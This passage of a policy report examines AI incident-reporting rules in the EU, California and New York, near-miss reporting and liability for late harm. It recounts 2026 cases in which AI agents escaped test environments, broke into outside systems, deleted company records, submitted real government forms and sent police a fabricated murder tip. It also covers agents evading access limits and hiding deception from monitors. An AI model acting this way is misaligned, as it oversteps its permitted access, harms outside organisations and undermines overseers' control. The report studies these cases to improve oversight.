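| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In use; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
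| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Article 73 and the "reasonable likelihood" of a link

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

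- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, the company that puts it on the market, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or rank emergency patients.

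The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood" of one. In any case, it must report within a set number of days of becoming aware of the serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues list these limits as two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for everything else. After a death, the provider must report even if it only suspects that its system was the cause.

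Under the "reasonable likelihood" test, a provider cannot wait for proof that its system caused harm before reporting it. Suppose a hospital's triage program gives low priority to a patient with chest pain, who then suffers lasting heart damage. It may take months to establish whether the program was at fault or a nurse entered the symptoms wrongly. But if the logs show that the program received the correct symptoms and still gave the patient low priority, a causal link is already reasonably likely and the provider has to report the incident.

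The Act does not say how likely a causal link must be before an incident has to be reported. The EU's medical device rules use a test that sounds easier to meet, requiring a manufacturer to report if a causal link is "reasonably possible". The difference hardly matters for a sudden injury with good logs, but it could matter a great deal for an illness with many causes.

A provider that cannot answer every question in time may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 itself sets no deadline for the complete report. The provider must also investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement protects evidence after a sudden failure but does little for a slow one, because by the time anyone recognises it, the provider may have replaced the system several times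 for ordinary commercial reasons.

The duty's starting date is less settled than its text. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), published that September with draft guidance and a reporting form, gave the date as August 2026. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules would classify as high-risk, so on that timetable it has almost no practical effect in December 2026. The draft guidance was open for comment until 7 November 2025, so companies could not treat its examples and definitions as final.

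### The Code of Practice and its four-weekly updates

Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (the type used in chatbots) must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show its compliance with the Act in another way. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. As under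 Article 73, the developer must report even without proof if it considers a causal link reasonably likely.

After the first report, the Code requires the developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The developer must then file a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. For example, if a developer resolves an incident on 1 June, it must file the final report by 31 July.

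| Report | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Initial report | 16 March |
| First update | 13 April |
| Second update | 11 May |
| Final report | 31 July |

This resembles the schedule for European banks, and it has the same weakness with slow harm because it depends on the date of resolution. Sidhu and colleagues found a similar gap in the Commission's reporting form, which asks for an incident's "end date" without defining whether that is the day the developer fixed the system or the day people stopped being harmed. The two dates are usually close together for a payment failure but could be years apart for a delayed illness. In that case, a developer that used the earlier date would stop sending updates before most of the patients fell ill.

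The first dispute over these rules concerns what a report must contain. After OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face, the company notified the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in, because it caused no death, injury or other outcome listed in the Act. Commission guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding.

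### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
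4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The second is narrower than it sounds, because a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

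A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A developer that learns more after its first report is allowed, but not required, to file an amended one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition of a safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with California's definition. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and essentially the same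 definition. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

A shorter deadline is of little use if the definition of a reportable incident excludes most events. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November 2026 that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met California's standard. A deadline also doesn't limit how long a company can take to notice an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the example of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline would have covered only the time between detection and notification, but most of the delay came before detection.

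### A companion app whose users fall ill three years later

Suppose a small company launches a companion app in the EU, California and New York in January 2027. The app runs on a frontier model from a much larger developer. About 200,000 people use it for several hours a day, sleep less and gradually stop seeing friends. From 2030, 1,300 of them a year enter hospital with severe depression, compared with 1,000 in a similar group who never used the app. In November 2032, a university study finds the 300 extra cases a year and attributes them to the app.

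Article 73's reporting duty would probably never apply, because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An app that inferred emotions from users' voices might qualify, and one sold as a treatment for depression would come mainly under the medical device rules. If the app did count as high-risk, the company would have to monitor it throughout its life, but its data would show long conversations and loyal customers, not hospital admissions. An employer or hospital that runs a high-risk system must also tell the provider about serious incidents, but the Act places no such duty on people who use an app in their private lives.

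The 2032 study would finally make the company aware that the app causes illness, but not which patients it made ill. The chance that it caused any one patient's illness is 300 in 1,300, or 23 per cent. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, the company has to report none of the 1,300 cases, even though the app makes 300 people ill every year. If it means a realistic possibility, the company has to report all of them, including 1,000 illnesses a year that it did not cause. The sensible reading is that the excess as a whole is one serious incident, but the Act refers to harm to "a person's health" and, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, never defines "incident" on its own.

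The study is more likely to lead to a report under the Code. The Code covers the developer of the underlying model, whatever the app's purpose, and signatories are expected to look for serious incidents in outside sources such as research papers, news reports and incident databases. The developer could hardly overlook a prominent study, and would have 15 days to report after becoming aware of its model's role. It could still dispute that role by arguing that the app's design caused the harm and that another model would have had the same effect.

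The duty to report would not arise in California or New York. Nobody stole the model, it deceived no one, and its developer never lost control of it. The 300 illnesses a year far exceed California's threshold of 50, but they did not come from a single incident, and providing companionship is not on the list of catastrophic behaviours. The small company that runs the app and knows its users is not a frontier developer, so neither law would require it to report.

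Another Californian law, SB 243 on companion chatbots, comes closer. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without any single event having to trigger the report. An official who saw referrals double between 2028 and 2030 would have a reason to ask questions two years before the study. However, the count covers only users who show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it would rise with the number of users even if the app had become safer.

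Suppose the model's developer had reported an early case, in which one user attempted suicide in March 2027. The developer added a filter and sent its final report that July. The 2032 study suggests that this was the first case of many and that the filter missed the real cause. The Code does not expressly require the developer to reopen the 2027 report. The later illnesses may need new reports, but the old one would still list the original cause and severity unless someone chose to correct it. The Code requires developers to keep incident records for at least five years, so the developer could lawfully have deleted the 2027 file by the time of the study.

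### What a first report can leave out

A short first report is easier to file on time. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the number of users harmed, and whether the harm can be put right, may be better left for a follow-up report because both are hard to judge at the start. The Commission's form already treats causes this way. The first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root cause. The OECD's form and one proposed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, call for much more information about causes from the outset.

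Sidhu and colleagues also designed their own form. The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and reports on the same incident share a number.

| Needed in the first report | Can wait |
|---|---|
| When the incident started and ended, and when someone detected it | How many users and other people it affected |
| The model's name and version, and its intended use | The economic damage |
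| Who or what was affected, and the type of harm | Technical details of the model and how it interacted with other systems |
| Suspected causes | A full causal analysis |

Reporters mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. An official can then tell a confirmed total of three people from a count of three so far, with the total unknown. A form with room only for a number would show both as "3".

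An OpenAI incident in Australia supports early reporting. One of the company's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the company took a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

The form suits the companion app less well. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, but the app functioned normally throughout. The fields a company can fill in later are the ones that determine how severe the harm is. In the imagined 2027 report, "one user affected" would have been accurate at the time, and only a later count could have shown otherwise. Letting a company leave a field blank works if someone has to return to it on a fixed date. The Code calls for updates every four weeks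 while an incident is open, whereas Article 73 sets no date for the second report and California makes an amended report optional.

### How much should companies have to report?

Supporters of narrow triggers want companies to know quickly whether they must report an event. A developer with 72 hours to report can recognise a death or a stolen model more easily than it can decide whether a chatbot "contributed to distress". If the penalty for not reporting is high, its lawyers will tell it to report everything. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider duty could burden both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report. If a regulator received a report on each of the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning, it would need 2,500 full-time staff to spend five minutes reading each one.

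The argument for broader reporting is that some patterns appear only in aggregate. One complaint about a companion app means little, but 500 similar ones might justify an investigation. Dixon and Frase, of CSET, have argued for mandatory reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses. Narrow laws may also fall short of their own purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and lists ensuring that the government receives enough information on serious incidents as a remaining task. If even the break-ins of 2026 did not clearly meet the law's definition, its incident reports are producing little of that evidence.

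Other critics want to change who reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act selects models by the resources used to train them, which are a poor guide to the risks of an agent built on a model. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people use it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see what goes wrong, so they would extend reporting along the whole supply chain. With the companion app, too, the company that owes a report is not the one that knows the users. Matias and Zhang also warn that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

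To catch the companion app's effects earlier, the authorities needed a comparison between users and other people. A lower severity threshold would not have helped, because severe depression is already serious harm. One model is European medical device law, which requires manufacturers to report single serious incidents and also any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of lesser ones. A similar rule for AI would need an agreed baseline and would still miss patients who never complain. But it would largely resolve the objection about volume, because 500 complaints would produce one report instead of 500. The argument for narrow triggers is good for reports on single events but much weaker as a reason to collect nothing else.

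### The federal demand of October 2026

The US government took up AI incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI companies had to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the story. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

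The demand was broad but had little legal force. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such events. A company that ignored the task force would be more likely to anger the government, and perhaps lose government contracts, than to be fined.

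The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification", but that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

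On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices, from limiting what an AI agent can reach to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. This definition is much wider than California's because it does not require harm to anyone outside the company. However, it covers only the system's own conduct. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

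The guidance asks companies to prepare severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but leaves common scores for future work. Until the agencies write them, two companies could rate the same event differently. The guidance's practices on evidence are more immediately useful. As Hoefer describes them, they include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did and a root-cause analysis. An investigator could use these records to correct a mistaken first report, if the company still had them.

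None of this would apply to the companion app, which did what its makers intended. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It is less clear who is responsible for products already in use. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

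Under any of these regimes, fear of penalties can discourage companies from reporting candidly because, as Hoefer notes, a frank report can also help someone suing or prosecuting them. Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that on 12 November task force officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure. Easing liability could bring in more reports of events that companies already know about, but it would give them no new reason to look for illnesses among people who stopped using a product years ago. If the protection were too broad, it could also remove one of the few reasons they now have to look.

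## Near misses and the AI agent incidents of 2026

US aviation regulators have offered pilots some protection from penalties in return for candid reports since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

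NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove the names. The regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim call the scheme the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator.

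### When a near miss looks like a success

Near-miss reports help only if the people who read them see the danger. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry two weeks later, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But investigators found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs, and managers had come to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket. NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, without fixing the problem.

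The earlier safe landings were weaker evidence than they looked. If each flight that lost foam had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there would still be a 52 per cent chance that 65 such flights in a row would all land safely.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who launched a spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the endings differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a fault, and only a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success,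 and lower after the failure.

In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely. Everyone received the same forecast and odds of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 per cent of that group chose to drive, compared with about 13 per cent of the others. Some of this difference could be reasonable, since surviving a storm is slight evidence that storms are survivable. In later work with a colleague, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious if the near miss had done visible damage nearby, such as a storm that dropped a tree on a neighbour's car. Readers may therefore learn more from a near-miss report if it describes how close the harm came.

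### Do hundreds of near misses precede each injury?

Safety managers often justify collecting near misses by pointing out that hundreds occur for every injury. The figure comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, arrived at 600 near misses and ten minor injuries for each serious injury. Wei and Heim cite a ratio of 300 near misses to each harmful event, along with hospital studies in which 82 per cent of safety events caused no injury, 18 per cent a minor injury and fewer than 1 per cent a serious one.

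| | Harmless events per injury of any kind | Harmless events per serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | 10 | 300 |
| Bird | 55 | 600 |
| Hospital studies | Between 4 and 5 | More than 80 |

The claim is roughly right for serious injuries but badly wrong for injuries in general, and even for serious injuries the evidence is weak. Heinrich's original records have disappeared, so nobody can check his count, and Bird took his near misses from interviews with workers rather than accident reports. The ratio also depends on the hazard, because a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a slip on a wet floor.

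Applying any of these ratios to AI would be a mistake. The early labels in the AI Incident Database show the reverse pattern, with far more cases of harm than near misses. The most likely reason is that journalists seldom hear about near misses, because the companies that see them have had little reason to publish them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the search that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models had broken into several outside computers over five days, apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The breach was an incident for Hugging Face and also a near miss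 for something worse, because the same skills used against a hospital could have injured patients.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on Thursday 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by Friday. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected, and they entered the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, the model's actions affected 15 outside computers. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

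The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which contained the incidents. But Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

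| Event | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | Hugging Face, in July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 9 October |

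Finding the four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the wider search. A search that caught only 60 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic judged that the three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that judgement. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

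Anthropic reached the new view partly through experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made one model, Claude Mythos 5, more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The experiments also changed the assessment of an unreleased research model that had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In July Anthropic had cited the stop as grounds for "cautious optimism" because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Like the participants who read about the spacecraft, Anthropic had judged the earlier decisions more favourably because the outcome was good.

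Anthropic's account of the harm also became more serious. In July it wrote that a third model, Opus 4.7, had extracted login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Unlike OpenAI in its posts about GPT-4o, Anthropic explained why it had changed its mind about the cause. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

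Other records contain only the initial account. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 1 September, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments and places them between April and July. Eight days later, it was known that this explanation was incomplete and that the break-ins had begun three months earlier than the entry states.

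Some critics prefer the original explanation. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the year's testing failures came from faulty environments that long-established cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But poor isolation explains only why the models could reach real systems, not why they attacked them.

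Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute are better evidence on that point, because the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. However, the model ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

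The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the overall risk from misalignment, in which models pursue aims or act in ways their developers did not intend. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it was less certain than before. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, left the Fukushima rating at 5 while the size of the release was unknown.

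### The smaller events of October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around limits on access to data and evaded restrictions on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that these events had minimal real-world impact and were "significantly less severe" than the break-ins from a security and alignment perspective.

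The visa applications belonged to this group. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model used the real one. Hoefer reports that all 20 applications were incomplete and that the State Department processed none of them.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to rank. A model testing randomly chosen websites posed as someone who might know about an unsolved murder. The police website flagged the message as spam, so it never reached the staff who check tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said their safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to invent information about a homicide.

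Anthropic was probably right to rank the tip below an attack that deleted a company's records. But "minimal real-world impact" describes the outcome, which was good because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. If such a filter catches nine in ten false tips, one in ten would still reach the people who check tips for the police. The nuclear scale avoids this problem by rating near misses on which safeguards failed and which remained. Under that approach, an event stopped by the developer's own controls would rate lower than one stopped only by an outside filter, even if neither hurt anyone.

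The tip would probably count as a hazard for the OECD but could be an incident in the AI Incident Database.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the incident did not meet the threshold in SB 53. The likely reason is that nobody was injured, and without an injury the law requires a report only if there is a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

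Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law that would require monitoring of models during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert suggested that the new requirements might hold back competitors. Monitoring would help companies notice such events sooner, but it would not make the events reportable unless the definition changed too.

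Reporting requirements in the EU are less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report even this one. Much depends on whether a compromised computer system counts as serious harm to property, one of the outcomes the Act lists. Even if it does, the definition might not cover a model that entered a company's systems and left without damaging anything. The Act also mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover incidents involving unreleased models. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved a model built only for internal research.

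### GovAI's proposals

The public learned of the 2026 incidents only through independent researchers and announcements by AI companies, their victims and government testers. Zaheed Kara makes this point in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research centre published in September 2026. Kara's seven recommendations to lawmakers are to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
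2. cover events during training, testing and a company's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses;
4. make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

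Independent investigation already happens by agreement. METR's contract to examine Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended only if both sides agree, and lets employees share confidential information. Under Kara's proposal, investigating a sufficiently serious event would not require the company's consent. US transport offers a precedent in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate. Wei and Heim find that this lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to cooperate.

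The burden of near-miss reporting depends almost entirely on what triggers a report. If every sign that a model had reached the internet required one, Anthropic's search alone would have produced 9.2 million reports, but the same search ended with four serious incidents. A law could require individual reports when an agent acts on a real outside system without permission, or when only luck or somebody else's safeguard prevents harm. Totals every few months would be enough for attempts that the developer's own controls blocked.

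Regulators would also need a way to grade near misses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each event on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to hide this. Twenty-five events in the catalogue involve both, and in five of those the agent's deception could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these events succeeded in disabling monitors or erasing the evidence from its logs. A regulator could use scores like these to choose which near misses to investigate first.

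Self-incrimination is a harder objection. Anthropic found its incidents by searching records that no outsider could see, and it had to tell organisations that its model had broken into their systems. A company that expected lawsuits or prosecution to follow might search less thoroughly or keep fewer records. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a law can force them to report what they know, but it is much harder to make them search for incidents in the first place.

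Safe harbours are meant to change that incentive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Such protection can be narrow. The aviation scheme, for example, covers unintentional violations but not accidents.

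Aviation also protects people who report incidents by removing their names, but this would rarely work for AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the Hugging Face break-in would identify OpenAI. AI companies would instead need legal limits on how others could use a report. One option is to stop plaintiffs from using the report as proof of fault while leaving the underlying logs available to them. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted could still sue, and Anthropic would lose less by writing frankly.

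### What a near-miss record has to keep

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident. This omission matters for re-rating. Anthropic could revise its explanation in September because it still had the transcripts and the models. With only a summary written in July, it would have had little more than the July explanation to work from.

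| What to keep | What a later reviewer could check | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model did and the results it received, as well as its reasoning | Whether its stated reasons fit its actions | Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that the targets were simulated |
| The exact version of the model and the test set-up | Whether it would do the same again | Reruns suggested that one model's decision to stop was luck |
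| What prevented the harm, and who controlled it | Whether the same safeguard would work next time | A police spam filter stopped the false tip |
| Who was exposed, and how to contact them | Whether harm appeared later | Two organisations had not noticed the break-ins |
| Every rating, with its date and reasons | Whether the facts or the judgement changed | Anthropic revised the cause within six weeks |

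Keeping contact details conflicts with the way aviation protects people who report incidents. Once NASA removes the names from a report, nobody can ask the pilot further questions. That is acceptable for learning general lessons, but it makes a single event difficult to re-rate. An independent body could instead keep the names sealed and contact people only if new evidence appeared.

Keeping full transcripts is also risky, because they may contain passwords or personal data that the model took. Developers could remove or encrypt that material and keep the rest. They would also need to keep the transcripts long enough to find incidents that went unnoticed at first. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, so a company that deleted its test logs after six months would probably never have known about such an incident.

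## Liability for harm that appears late, 1949 to December 2026

A person who discovers an injury late may be too late to sue. Courts apply a limitation period, the time within which an injured person must start a lawsuit, because witnesses die, records disappear and companies need to know when old risks have ended. Starting the period on the day of the event can be fair after a road accident, but if a disease takes decades to develop, the period could end before the first symptom.

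### Urie and the discovery rule

Tom Urie, a fireman on American steam locomotives, breathed silica dust at work for about 30 years. Doctors diagnosed him with silicosis, a lung disease, in 1940, and he sued on 25 November 1941, according to a later appeal ruling, *Young v. Clinchfield Railroad Company*. Federal law gave him three years to sue. The railroad argued that his time had run out because he must have contracted the disease before 25 November 1938.

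The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). It held that the railroad's reading would leave Urie "only a delusive remedy", because he would have had to diagnose his disease before he had symptoms. It also rejected the view that each breath of dust started a new claim. Under that view, Urie could have recovered only for his last 18 months of employment, and a man who had moved to a dust-free job more than three years before his diagnosis would have got nothing. The court did not think Congress had meant to penalise "blameless ignorance". A Californian court quoted that phrase in *Coots v. Southern Pacific Co* (1958).

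Under the discovery rule that developed from such cases, the limitation period starts when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. The drawback is that a company can no longer tell from the date of an exposure when its liability will end. Courts also have to decide what a sick person should have realised years earlier.

Courts can be strict about when the time limit for suing starts. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled against a veteran who had lost hearing after treatment in a government hospital. A doctor told him the probable cause in January 1969, but he didn't sue until 1972, after another doctor had told him that the treatment was negligent. The court held that his two-year limit had started in 1969, because he already knew of his injury and its cause.

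### What social media users should have known

Lawyers for young people suing the social media companies relied on the discovery rule. They argued that their clients could not reasonably have connected their injuries with the apps earlier, and that the companies had concealed what they knew. Many of these plaintiffs hardly needed the argument, because California's two-year limit for personal injury suits does not start before a plaintiff turns 18. K.G.M., for example, was 20 when she won her verdict.

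The discovery rule matters much more to older users. Suppose a Californian woman turned 18 in 2016, developed an eating disorder in 2017 and sued Meta in 2024. Without the rule, her time to sue ended in 2019. If the clock started when Facebook's research leaked in September 2021, her time ended in September 2023. She would have to persuade the court that she had not learned the cause of her own illness from slides about other girls.

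Both sides risk contradicting themselves. A company that tells jurors in 2026 that science has not shown social media to cause illness will struggle to argue that a teenager should have known in 2019 that it did. A plaintiff who says the danger was obvious to the company has to explain why it was not obvious to her. The leaked research helps her explain the difference, because the company had seen it and she had not.

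### Long-stops

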